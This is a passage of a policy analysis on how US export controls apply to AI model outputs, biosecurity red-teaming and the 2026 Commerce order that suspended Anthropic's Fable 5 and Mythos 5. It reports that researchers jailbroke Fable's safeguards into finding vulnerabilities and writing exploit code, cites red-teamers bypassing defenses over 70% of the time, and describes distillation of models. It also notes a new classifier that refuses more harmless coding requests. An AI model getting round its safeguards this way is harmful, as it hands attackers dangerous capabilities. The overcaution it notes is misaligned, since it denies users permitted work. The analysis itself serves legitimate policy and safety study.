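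Even a tiny error rate could in theory lead to large penalties. Suppose a model gives foreign users 100 million answers a day and one in 10 million contains information that needs a license. That would be ten violations a day, with a combined maximum civil penalty of about $3.7 million under the EAR for each day's violations. The number of answers and the error rate are invented, and an agency would be unlikely to seek anything like that sum, but the example shows why developers would want guidance from the agencies. Most answers raise no such problem because they repeat public information, although a model may combine public facts into a procedure that nobody has published.

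### What the Law Reform Institute tested

The best evidence that public models produce controlled information is still the Law Reform Institute's tests, which used plain questions and no jailbreaks. An ITAR expert judged that models from four U.S. developers had each given probable technical data in at least one category of the Munitions List. Just Security argues that a determined adversary would get much more, citing research in which professional red-teamers bypassed models' defenses more than 70% of the time. That is likely for subjects the models normally refuse to discuss, but less certain for subjects they already discuss freely, because there a jailbreak has few refusals to bypass.

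The Institute calls the tests a proof of concept, and they support only a limited conclusion. Nobody manufactured anything to check the answers, and the published account gives neither the number of questions nor the share that produced controlled information. The result depends on one expert's judgment, not a State Department ruling. The Institute withheld the categories to avoid giving readers a guide to evading the ITAR, so the result can't be taken as evidence about biology.

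The Institute also wants the government to reassess how the rules apply to AI, so it isn't a neutral party. Another team could check the central claim fairly easily by asking several classification experts to assess the same answers, without telling them which came from a model, and measuring how often they agreed.

### The order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model on June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

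At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He wrote that the company needed a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

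Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

Officials and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including some of its own older ones, could reproduce the exploit code.

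Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which Commerce can impose a license requirement on one company without first publishing a rule. Commerce had previously sent such letters to chipmakers about sales to China. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in this one:

- The Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
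- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order poorly because Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, while Lutnick restricted every foreign national, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual reason to worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide requirement on that basis unprecedented. The first ground is broader, but Commerce still had to show that using a model is an export.

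### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, and to their foreign employees, without a license. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list covers more than 100 U.S. institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the license requirement for that model. He left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

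Meanwhile Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his statement, which expressly included deemed exports. Anthropic restored access the next day.

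One customer, Legion LegalTech, had already sued. The U.S. company makes software for lawyers and employed developers in Canada who used Fable 5. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that losing the model threatened the company's survival. Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims by July 7, according to *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026).

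The suit therefore left no ruling on whether Commerce had the power it claimed, and BIS hasn't disowned that power. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that companies now know BIS has "tools" to limit the spread of models, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said that "is informed" letters don't need the sign-off from State, Defense and Energy that license applications need. Another developer could thus receive a similar order with as little warning.

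### Does using a model "release" it?

The Harvard Law Review essay argues that Commerce misread its own rules. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a release has to reveal something about that technology or code. Fable's users receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, architecture or code. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that seeing an item briefly isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology alone isn't one.

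Commerce could respond that users can learn a model's abilities without seeing inside it. In "distillation", a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the object code that computers run, but the EAR still exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay argues that if such laborious extraction doesn't count, the possibility of distillation shouldn't either.

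The comparison is persuasive for someone who asks a few questions about Nipah virus. It is weaker for someone who sends millions of questions to copy the model, because that person may succeed in extracting the technology. That would give Commerce a reason to restrict that user, but not every foreign user.

Some lawyers are more sympathetic to Commerce. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, finds the government's case persuasive because export law has long covered intangible technology and it can be prudent to stop a deemed export first and examine the technical evidence later. This supports acting quickly once there is an export, but it doesn't explain how using a model reveals the technology inside it.

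The essay also suggests that Anthropic might have relied on the exclusion for published software. That defense looks weaker, because none of the hundreds of millions of people who could use Fable received a copy they could pass on.

Before Bloomberg published the letter, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, proposed a different basis for the order. Under his theory, the relevant technology is in the model's answers, because an answer that helps someone build a controlled cyber tool may itself be controlled technology. Commerce then wouldn't need to show that users receive the model. But to justify banning all foreign use, it would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop such answers, which was the fact in dispute.

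The Harvard essay replies that Lutnick named two models rather than a class of answers, and didn't identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. It adds that answers a model hasn't yet written give only potential access to technology. These are good objections to using Rozenshtein's theory to defend the June order, but they don't refute the narrower claim that a particular answer can be an export. The essay accepts that a developer "obviously" releases each answer to the user who receives it.

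For biosecurity tests, it matters most whether a particular answer is an export. A British red-teamer probably doesn't receive an export just by logging in to a model in San Francisco. If the model then generates instructions for preparing Nipah virus in a listed physical form, she has probably received ITAR technical data. The same session could contain 50 harmless answers and one that needed a license, and nobody would know which until the model had written it.

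### Was biology a reason, and who lost access?

The reasons that officials and Anthropic gave publicly for the order concerned software vulnerabilities and cyberattacks, not biology. The order therefore doesn't show how Commerce would treat a model's answers about pathogens.

Commerce might find an order about biological weapons easier to justify in one respect. Section 744.4 of the EAR, which covers items destined for use in such weapons, applies to every country, so a worldwide requirement would fit that section better than it fit section 744.22. BIS can also issue "is informed" letters under section 744.4, but it would still have to link the model to a risk of weapons use and explain why a user's access was an export.

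The order required Anthropic's foreign employees to have a license to use either model until June 26, and to use Fable 5 until June 30. Anthropic was training Fable's new classifier during this period. Rozenshtein had warned that strict controls on a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. Anthropic finished the classifier in less than three weeks, but it hasn't said whether the restriction slowed the work or how many employees it affected.

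The effect on outside evaluators is less clear. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) names the UK AI Security Institute among the organizations that tested Fable's safeguards before release. The order's terms would have covered the institute, and the June 26 exemption went to U.S. organizations. But Anthropic hasn't said whether the institute was still testing either model on June 12, so the order may not have interrupted its work. CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards.

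*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, warns that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated, including to find jailbreaks. A sudden ban on foreign users undermines that access, and the next ban might also fall more heavily on foreign evaluators. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. A company that can sort its users this way could obey a similar order by blocking only the foreign ones, and would then be under less pressure to get the order lifted quickly.

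### A reason to test, and a limit on who can

If a developer is liable for controlled information in its model's answers, it has a strong reason to find out what the model will tell people before releasing it. For example, if a biosecurity test shows that the model corrects mistakes in producing Nipah virus, the developer can train it to refuse. But an ordinary safety test may miss some controlled information, such as a safe way to destroy a culture of a listed virus.

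The same theory makes the test itself risky. A model under test may have few safeguards, and internal versions can be more capable than public ones, according to Just Security. If a Brazilian contractor in San Francisco asks such a model about Nipah virus and gets the unpublished correction, the developer has made a deemed export to Brazil. The developer can't classify the answer first, because the contractor reads it as soon as the model writes it. A U.S. person could ask the question and pass on the answer after a review, but then the contractor couldn't ask follow-up questions during the conversation.

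If a developer's test report shows that its model often gives foreign users information that needs a license, and managers release the model anyway, prosecutors could use the report as evidence that a later violation was willful. Skipping the tests wouldn't protect the developer from most civil penalties, which can apply even if it didn't know about the problem. A report followed by a serious attempt to fix the problem would be much better evidence of good faith than no report.

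The Fable case gives developers a more practical reason to be cautious about sharing results. An outside team found a jailbreak, the government learned of it, and the developer's newest products became unavailable worldwide three days after their release. Kessler told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI does that kind of assessment for Commerce. A developer that shares a worrying biological result with CAISI is therefore sharing it with the department that can restrict the model. The developer may still prefer to share the result before release, when it can fix the problem without cutting off any customers.

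## What changes to the rules have been proposed, and what would they do?

The two main proposals would let AI developers share controlled test material with some foreign specialists without applying for a license each time. OpenAI asked for broad permission and stated few limits, while Bloomfield and colleagues suggested a narrower version with screening, records and audits. Neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have adopted either proposal as of December 2026. An executive order of June 2, 2026 created a voluntary review of advanced AI models, but it does not ease export controls for testers.

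### The two requests

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer asked the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to have BIS and DDTC provide "general authorizations" for exports and deemed exports related to AI safety work, or confirm that companies don't need them (Lehane, 2025). The aim is to let companies test with "vetted personnel" without a lengthy license process. The request was one item in a letter mostly about electricity, factories and jobs, sent while OSTP was collecting comments on rules that hold back AI.

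The general authorization in that request would be a standing permission for transfers that the rules control. The other half, confirming that nobody needs permission, would interpret the existing rules, and for some material that interpretation would be wrong. For example, page three of the Nipah file falls under 1E001, so BIS couldn't tell a developer that a Singaporean contractor may read that page without a license or an exception unless it changed the rule.

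In the letter, Lehane doesn't explain who would vet the personnel or which nationalities would qualify. His next request, for Justice Department immunity for child-safety testing, is more careful. It would cover companies only where they work under strict containment and follow protocols that the department or a similarly reputable body has cleared. OpenAI could have offered the same conditions for weapons testing, and the agencies could still impose them.

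Bloomfield and colleagues published a two-step proposal five weeks later. In the first step, BIS and DDTC would issue guidance on how to choose the right license for a biosecurity test, including licenses that last several years, and promise response times for test-related applications. BIS would also confirm that genuine tests don't need a license under the U.S.-person rule. In the second step, the agencies would write an EAR license exception and a matching ITAR exemption for approved organizations.

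| | OpenAI | Bloomfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | "AI safety work" on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive subjects | Biosecurity evaluations and mitigations, with similar relief for chemical, radiological and nuclear tests |
| Who could share | AI companies | Organizations the agencies approve |
| Who could receive | "Vetted personnel" | Screened people, possibly only from specified low-risk countries |
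| Other conditions | None stated | Biosecurity protocols, records kept for government review, periodic audits |

Bloomfield and colleagues offer their conditions as examples of what the agencies might require, so the proposal isn't yet a draft rule. Both proposals also leave a gap for nuclear testing, because relief from Commerce and State alone wouldn't cover information that the Energy Department controls. That department separately controls much of the help that Americans give to foreign nuclear programs, including some transfers of technology to foreign nationals in the United States.

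### Who could read the Nipah file?

A narrow EAR exception for "low-risk" countries might change little. If those countries were the members of the Australia Group, the exception would help their citizens mainly with ricin and saxitoxin, because they can already read page three without a license. It wouldn't help the Brazilian contractor in San Francisco, because Brazil isn't a member. To help him, BIS would have to include more countries or approve people individually.

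The ITAR exemption would make a bigger difference. The developer's British employee currently needs State Department approval to read page five, which covers preparing the virus in a listed physical form. With the exemption, she could read it as soon as the model produced it.

State may find that exemption harder to write because the Arms Export Control Act generally requires a binding bilateral agreement before the government exempts a whole country from arms licensing. State could argue that an exemption for one activity, open only to approved organizations and screened people, isn't a country exemption. The proposal looks safe partly because it includes a list of favored countries, but that list would weaken State's argument.

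Under OpenAI's version, the Brazilian and British readers could see both pages if they passed the vetting. A Chinese engineer who passed could also see them, unless the agencies added a country limit.

### Would too many people see dangerous material?

Both proposals would increase the number of foreign readers, and neither sets a maximum. Every additional reader could copy, lose or misuse a dangerous method.

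However, export licensing is a crude way to limit that risk. An unscreened American contractor can read the whole Nipah file today, while a German virologist with 20 years in high-security laboratories needs approval to read page five. The conditions that Bloomfield and colleagues suggest could leave the material better protected than it is now if the agencies required an approved organization to screen everyone who handles it, including Americans. This argument works for OpenAI's version only if someone defines the vetting.

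Both proposals extend to safeguard work, which is the harder case. Five specialists might be enough to judge a model's answer about a virus, but a company may use many more people to label examples for a misuse classifier. An exception could require the developer to give each person only the passages needed for the task, so most labelers would see harmless stand-ins or answers with the method removed.

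Licensing also gives managers an incentive to keep the group of readers small, because each foreign reader may require a license application. An exception would remove that incentive. Audits could replace some of it if an organization could lose its approval by sharing too widely, but they would have to examine who received the material and why, not just whether the company has a written policy.

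### What makes a test "bona fide"?

A company that wanted weapons information could call itself an AI evaluator. Officials can't easily check its motives, and a genuine red-teamer asks a model many of the same questions an attacker would.

An exception could instead depend on facts that officials can check, such as which developer ordered the test, who will receive the results and what the developer will do with them. In *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI*, submitted to OSTP, Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero (2025) of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggest a system that could help. CAISI would set biosecurity standards, and a program at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), would accredit outside evaluators to certify companies that meet them.

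Hopkins and colleagues designed this system to protect companies from lawsuits, and they don't ask for export relief. But BIS and DDTC could use its list of accredited evaluators to decide which organizations may use an exception. Government accreditation would also reduce the risk that companies would shop for a lenient certifier. Hopkins and colleagues raise this concern about a California bill that relies on private organizations.

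Before evaluators could be accredited, someone would have to write the standards to accredit them against. When Hopkins and colleagues wrote, CAISI ran its own tests but had issued no standards for how companies should respond to worrying biological abilities in their models. Small evaluators might also struggle to afford accreditation. Accreditation would show that an organization is competent, but not that a particular transfer is necessary, so the exception would still need a rule about who may receive what.

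### Are multiyear licenses enough?

The multiyear licenses that both agencies can already grant may be enough for a developer whose foreign evaluators rarely change and that can predict which agents its tests will cover.

Faster license amendments would help when a test turns out to involve a biological agent or require a specialist that the license doesn't name. If BIS promised to decide within a week whether an existing license could cover another vetted virologist, the developer might still finish a three-week test on time.

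That makes the guidance and faster review in the first step of Bloomfield and colleagues' proposal worth trying before a new exception, at least for EAR material. The case for an ITAR exemption is stronger because State must approve nearly every foreign reader. Even for ITAR material, the agencies could learn a good deal by granting a few multiyear approvals and recording how often testers had to ask for changes, which neither proposal reports.

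### Would relief make developers less careful?

Bloomfield and colleagues concede that export controls can encourage testing, because a developer may be liable for its public model's outputs to foreign users. An exception that also removed that liability would weaken the incentive to test.

The agencies can avoid this by limiting the exception to people doing the test. OpenAI's wording is riskier because "AI safety work" has no obvious boundary. A developer might describe an early release to 50,000 users as safety work because the users' conversations would help it find problems. An exception for named evaluators wouldn't cover that release.

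In a separate Just Security article, Khawam and Schnabel, two of the three lawyers behind the narrower proposal, discuss models' answers to ordinary users. They think no developer can prevent every controlled answer, so they want strict expectations for the most sensitive subjects and more flexibility for other dual-use information. They also want the government to consider "foreign availability", meaning whether users could get comparable answers from a model made abroad.

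Foreign availability is a reasonable test for ordinary engineering. If a Chinese model freely gives the same answer, blocking it in an American model protects little and drives customers away from the American company. But foreign availability is a poor reason to relax controls on a method for producing a dangerous virus, because each additional source makes the method easier to find. To make the comparison, officials would also have to get the foreign model to produce the dangerous answer.

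### How cybersecurity researchers got an exclusion

BIS has already eased its rules for people who handle dangerous information to fix a problem. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate controls on arms and dual-use items, agreed to control tools and technology for "intrusion software", meaning software that defeats a computer's protections. BIS proposed a U.S. version in May 2015 and received nearly 300 comments. Security researchers pointed out that they have to describe a flaw to the company that will repair it, and that the same description can help an intruder.

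BIS didn't adopt that proposal. The United States went back to the other Wassenaar governments, and in December 2017 they agreed to exclude two kinds of defensive work. BIS adopted the exclusions in an October 2021 interim rule, *Information Security Controls: Cybersecurity Items*, which took effect in March 2022, nearly seven years after the first proposal.

A note to one entry on the Commerce list excludes technology for "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the controls on intrusion software. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analyzing it with them, in order to resolve it. Incident response means exchanging "necessary information" about a cybersecurity incident with people with similar responsibilities. A second note preserves the government's right to check that exporters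 comply.

BIS also created a license exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, for items that remain controlled. It allows exports to most countries but has tighter limits for many foreign governments and for private users in countries such as China and Russia. The limits on private users don't apply to deemed exports. Nobody can use the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

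For biology, the most useful part is the definition, which depends on what people are doing and who receives the information. A similar rule could cover sharing a model's hazardous answer with people responsible for evaluating or correcting that model, as far as they need it for that work. The rule would have to mention evaluators, because the cybersecurity wording would cover an engineer who retrains the model but might leave out the Brazilian contractor, who only grades its answers.

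Biosecurity testing differs from cybersecurity testing once the flaw is fixed. Information about a software flaw loses much of its value to an attacker once users install the fix. In a biosecurity test, the flaw is in the model but the dangerous information is about the pathogen, so training the model to refuse does not make that information less useful to an attacker. A biological exception would therefore need limits that the cybersecurity exclusion lacks, such as named recipients and a requirement to delete or return the material.

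Bloomfield and colleagues propose a license exception instead of removing tests from 1E001 altogether, and that choice seems sensible if speed matters. Most pathogen entries come from the Australia Group's common list, so removing tests would probably mean persuading the other members or departing from that list. A license exception leaves the entry unchanged, and each member already makes its own licensing decisions.

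### Sorting data by what a model could learn from it

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) makes a separate proposal, which would restrict some of the data that developers use to train biological models. It proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). The name deliberately resembles laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond.

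| Level | What the data could help a model learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything outside the other levels, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited users |
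| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility in virus families likely to infect people | Approval for each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | Changes that make potential human pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural forms | Advance screening, with the strictest security |

The framework rests on the idea that a model's abilities depend on its training data. Some early evidence supports this. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on related tasks. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting sequences from such viruses that it hadn't seen. But other models have predicted how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, without the experimental data that the upper levels emphasize. The paper accepts that its levels would need revision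 if models can generalize that well.

ECCN 1E001 covers information specific to making a named agent, while the data levels depend on what a model could learn from a dataset. Experimental data on how an unlisted virus spreads between people might therefore be EAR99 and still belong in BDL-3. Page three of the Nipah file is controlled technology, but it is a written correction to a production step, which doesn't resemble any of the data in the upper levels. Those levels also describe only viruses, so data about anthrax bacteria would be BDL-0 even though anthrax is on the Commerce list.

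The data levels would apply to researchers of every nationality. In the secure environments proposed for the upper levels, researchers would run their programs on the data there, and someone would check the results before releasing them. That arrangement could also suit a biosecurity test, but it wouldn't remove the need for a license, because a foreign grader who reads controlled technology on a secure screen has still received it.

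The framework would probably also cause disputes over how to classify data. Bloomfield and colleagues criticize existing research policies for asking scientists to judge whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", yet they use the same phrase to define four of their five levels. To fix this, they propose that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to turn the levels into objective rules that specify virus families, data types and quantities. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a fixed deadline, and an independent body would hear appeals.

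The board's rules would cover only new data, and officials would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak. Export controls on pathogen information would benefit from the same deadlines and appeals, but the framework doesn't propose changing the EAR or the ITAR.

### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2, 2026. It requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

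The order doesn't mention biology or export controls. A model with exceptional knowledge of virology but only modest hacking skills wouldn't qualify as a covered model. The order also doesn't authorize anyone to share controlled test results with foreign evaluators.

The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing of new models, but it preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Ten days after Trump signed it, Commerce used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The law firm HSF Kramer therefore questions how voluntary the review is, and it also cites press reports that the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. A developer might reasonably conclude that refusing a review is risky, even though the order imposes no penalty.

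The agencies had until August 1 to design the measuring process and the voluntary framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The same report describes a June 5 presidential memorandum that directs security agencies to work with industry on protecting advanced AI, which could include joint testing. The report doesn't describe any export authorization for that work.

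### Bills and agency guidance

Congress has considered bills that would require more testing. The Congressional Research Service (CRS) lists the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, which would require evaluations of some models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which covers security testing of frontier models. CRS mentions no relief from export controls in its summary of either. A law that required biosecurity tests without that relief could worsen the timing problem, because a developer would have to finish a test while waiting for permission to show the results to its own evaluators. The Remote Access Security Act would instead expand BIS's powers.

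The agencies can issue guidance or an EAR exception without waiting for Congress, but they may still be slow. A May 2025 executive order called for a new DNA-order screening framework within 90 days, and Hopkins and colleagues reported in late October that the framework hadn't appeared.

Commerce can act faster for a single company. Two weeks after restricting Mythos 5, it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the restriction. But the exemption didn't authorize them to receive information already controlled under 1E001 or the ITAR, so a Brazilian employee could use Mythos 5 again and still need a license to read its unpublished answer about Nipah virus.
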